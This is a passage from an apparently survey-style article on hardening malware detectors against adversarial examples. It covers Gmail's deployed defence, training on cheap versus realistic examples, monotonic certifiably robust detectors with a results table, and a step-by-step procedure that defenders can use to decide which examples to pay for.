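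Gradient attacks can be the easiest option when a model is public. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) agree that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients, because other methods are usually easier. But they found an exception in Gmail, where one component of the malware screening was identical to a model that Google had published. They developed a defence with Google's engineers that cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 20%, even when the attacker could change about four times as many bytes, and Google deployed it. They aimed to make the attack hard enough that this component would no longer be the easiest part of the system to attack, which is more achievable than stopping every attack.

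### Making the defence cheaper

A substitute that takes less computation helps defenders most when it exposes the same weaknesses as the real attack. Training on GreedyBlock's broken programs produced more robust Windows detectors than training on working malware, and Lucas and colleagues report that it took 91% less computation on average. Testing still requires working malware, so they also looked for quick measurements that predict a detector's robustness, such as how smoothly its output changes and how well it resists a simple attack. The predictions correlated with measured robustness at 0.90 or higher. The researchers could find the best detector with 20% to 50% of the usual computation by running the slow attacks only on those predicted to be most robust.

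A small set of realistic examples can also guide an attack that needs less computation, and *From Testing to Defenses* compares such a set to a compass. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest learning domain constraints from the set and adding them to PGD, or steering PGD toward the realistic examples, but they tested neither idea. Tong and colleagues' success with conserved features in PDF malware supports a similar approach.

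Defenders can reuse constraints when the model changes, whereas stored adversarial examples can lose their value. A rule about total bytes, for example, stays true for every later model that uses the same features, so the defender only has to learn it once. Learning the rules can be slow, though. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

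Language models have already made some realistic text examples easy to produce, including MixAT's paraphrases. Attackers can also use language models to reword their messages, so this doesn't clearly favour the defender.

### Features that an attacker can only increase

A defender can also avoid having to cover every possible edit by choosing features that attackers can't freely change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* develops this idea for Windows malware. It assumes an attacker without the program's source code, who can easily add imported functions, for example, but can't easily remove them.

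Let $M$ be the set of edits available to the attacker, and write $P \preceq_M P'$ if those edits can turn program $P$ into $P'$. With $\varphi$ for the feature mapping, $f$ for the detector's score and $\tau$ for the alarm threshold, the detector is robust if, whenever $P \preceq_M P'$,

$$f(\varphi(P)) \geq \tau \ \Rightarrow\ f(\varphi(P')) \geq \tau$$

A detector is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers its score. If the detector is monotonic and the attacker's edits never lower any feature, then no sequence of edits from $M$, however long, can lower the score, so the guarantee needs no perturbation budget.

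The guarantee makes ordinary detection harder. Suppose a detector subtracts the number of harmless imports from the number of suspicious ones and flags any program that scores above zero. It flags a program with 4 suspicious and 2 harmless imports, which scores 2. If the attacker adds 3 harmless imports, the score falls to −1 and the program gets through. A monotonic detector prevents this by never lowering the score for harmless imports, but it then loses a useful way to recognize ordinary software.

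The researchers chose 40 suitable features by hand, including the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, by running eight attacks for up to a minute each on 200 malicious files. The table gives percentages.

| Detector | Features | Clean AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2 | 81.0 |
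| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2 | 100 |
| Random forest | EMBER features that the sample attacks never lowered | 95.2 | 100 |
| ERDALT | EMBER, combined by a learned layer | 93.0 | 96.0 |

Only the monotonic trees have a guarantee, but requiring monotonicity lowered the AUC of the boosted trees by 16 points and improved their measured robustness by only one point. Most of the practical benefit came from choosing better features.

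For the last two rows, the researchers used 1,033 altered programs to learn what attackers can do. One method drops every feature that an attack lowered. The other, ERDALT, can combine features rather than drop them. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so a detector can safely use the sum. At AIMED's speed, making 1,033 examples would take about 13 hours.

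Adversarial training on the same number of examples remains competitive, with about 95% robustness and an AUC of up to 97.6%. All the attacks came from one software package, so the experiment doesn't show how well the learned features would work against attacks from a different tool. Even the formal guarantee no longer holds if the attacker has the source code and can remove imports.

### Do useless examples stay useless?

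Dyrmishi and colleagues advise that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, they never will, however much computing power is used. This advice would save defenders a lot of effort if it were reliable, but it rests only on their two tests, for text and Windows malware, with four times as many examples.

The advice is reasonable for more examples of exactly the same kind, but a better version might still work after a bad first result. For example, Lucas and colleagues developed GreedyBlock from greedy training, and it worked much better. This isn't a strict counterexample, because greedy training had helped somewhat from the start. The improvement also fits another recommendation by Dyrmishi and colleagues, to redesign unrealistic attacks instead of making them faster.

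A defender running a small trial can also stop too early. The PDF detector SL2013 needed ten rounds of retraining on examples from EvadeML, so a defender who checked the results after one round might have abandoned the training even though the examples were realistic.

Chance matters too. The Windows test used about 1,070 files, and with that many, a real gain of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With 100 files, even a gain of 10 points could. (These figures treat the tests of the two detectors as independent. Comparing the detectors file by file would reveal smaller differences.)

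### Choosing between cheap and realistic examples

The following procedure would let a defender find out which kind of example is worth paying for.

1. Look at past evasions. If most of them were unlike the training data, collect newer data before starting any adversarial training. Otherwise, list the edits that attackers can make and choose at least two realistic attacks that use different ones.
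2. Run both attacks against the undefended detector. If it already resists them, hardening has little to add. Keep one attack out of training altogether.
3. Make a few hundred realistic examples and train one detector on them. Train a second on the same number of unrealistic examples, and a third on as many unrealistic examples as the realistic budget would buy. Attack the current version of each detector again after every round, for several rounds. A fourth detector, trained on randomly altered examples, will show whether the attack's search adds anything.
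4. Test all four with the attack that you kept out of training, and let it adapt to each detector.
5. Set every detector to the false-alarm rate that it will have in use, and measure how much ordinary malware it catches there. Lucas and colleagues tried a defence that hides a random quarter of a program's executable bytes from the detector. It cut the Disp attack's success rate from 86% to 65%, but at one false alarm per thousand harmless files, the detector caught only 56% of ordinary malware, down from 96%.
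6. If the unrealistic examples do as well as the realistic ones, use them for training and save the realistic ones for testing. If they help only partly, add constraints or mix in realistic examples, then repeat the trial. If they don't help at all, check whether they fool the current model and whether they change the features that the real attacks change. When a redesigned version fails too, compare the cost of full realistic training with the cost of better features. Include the cost of repeating the training, because a malware detector may need an update every month.
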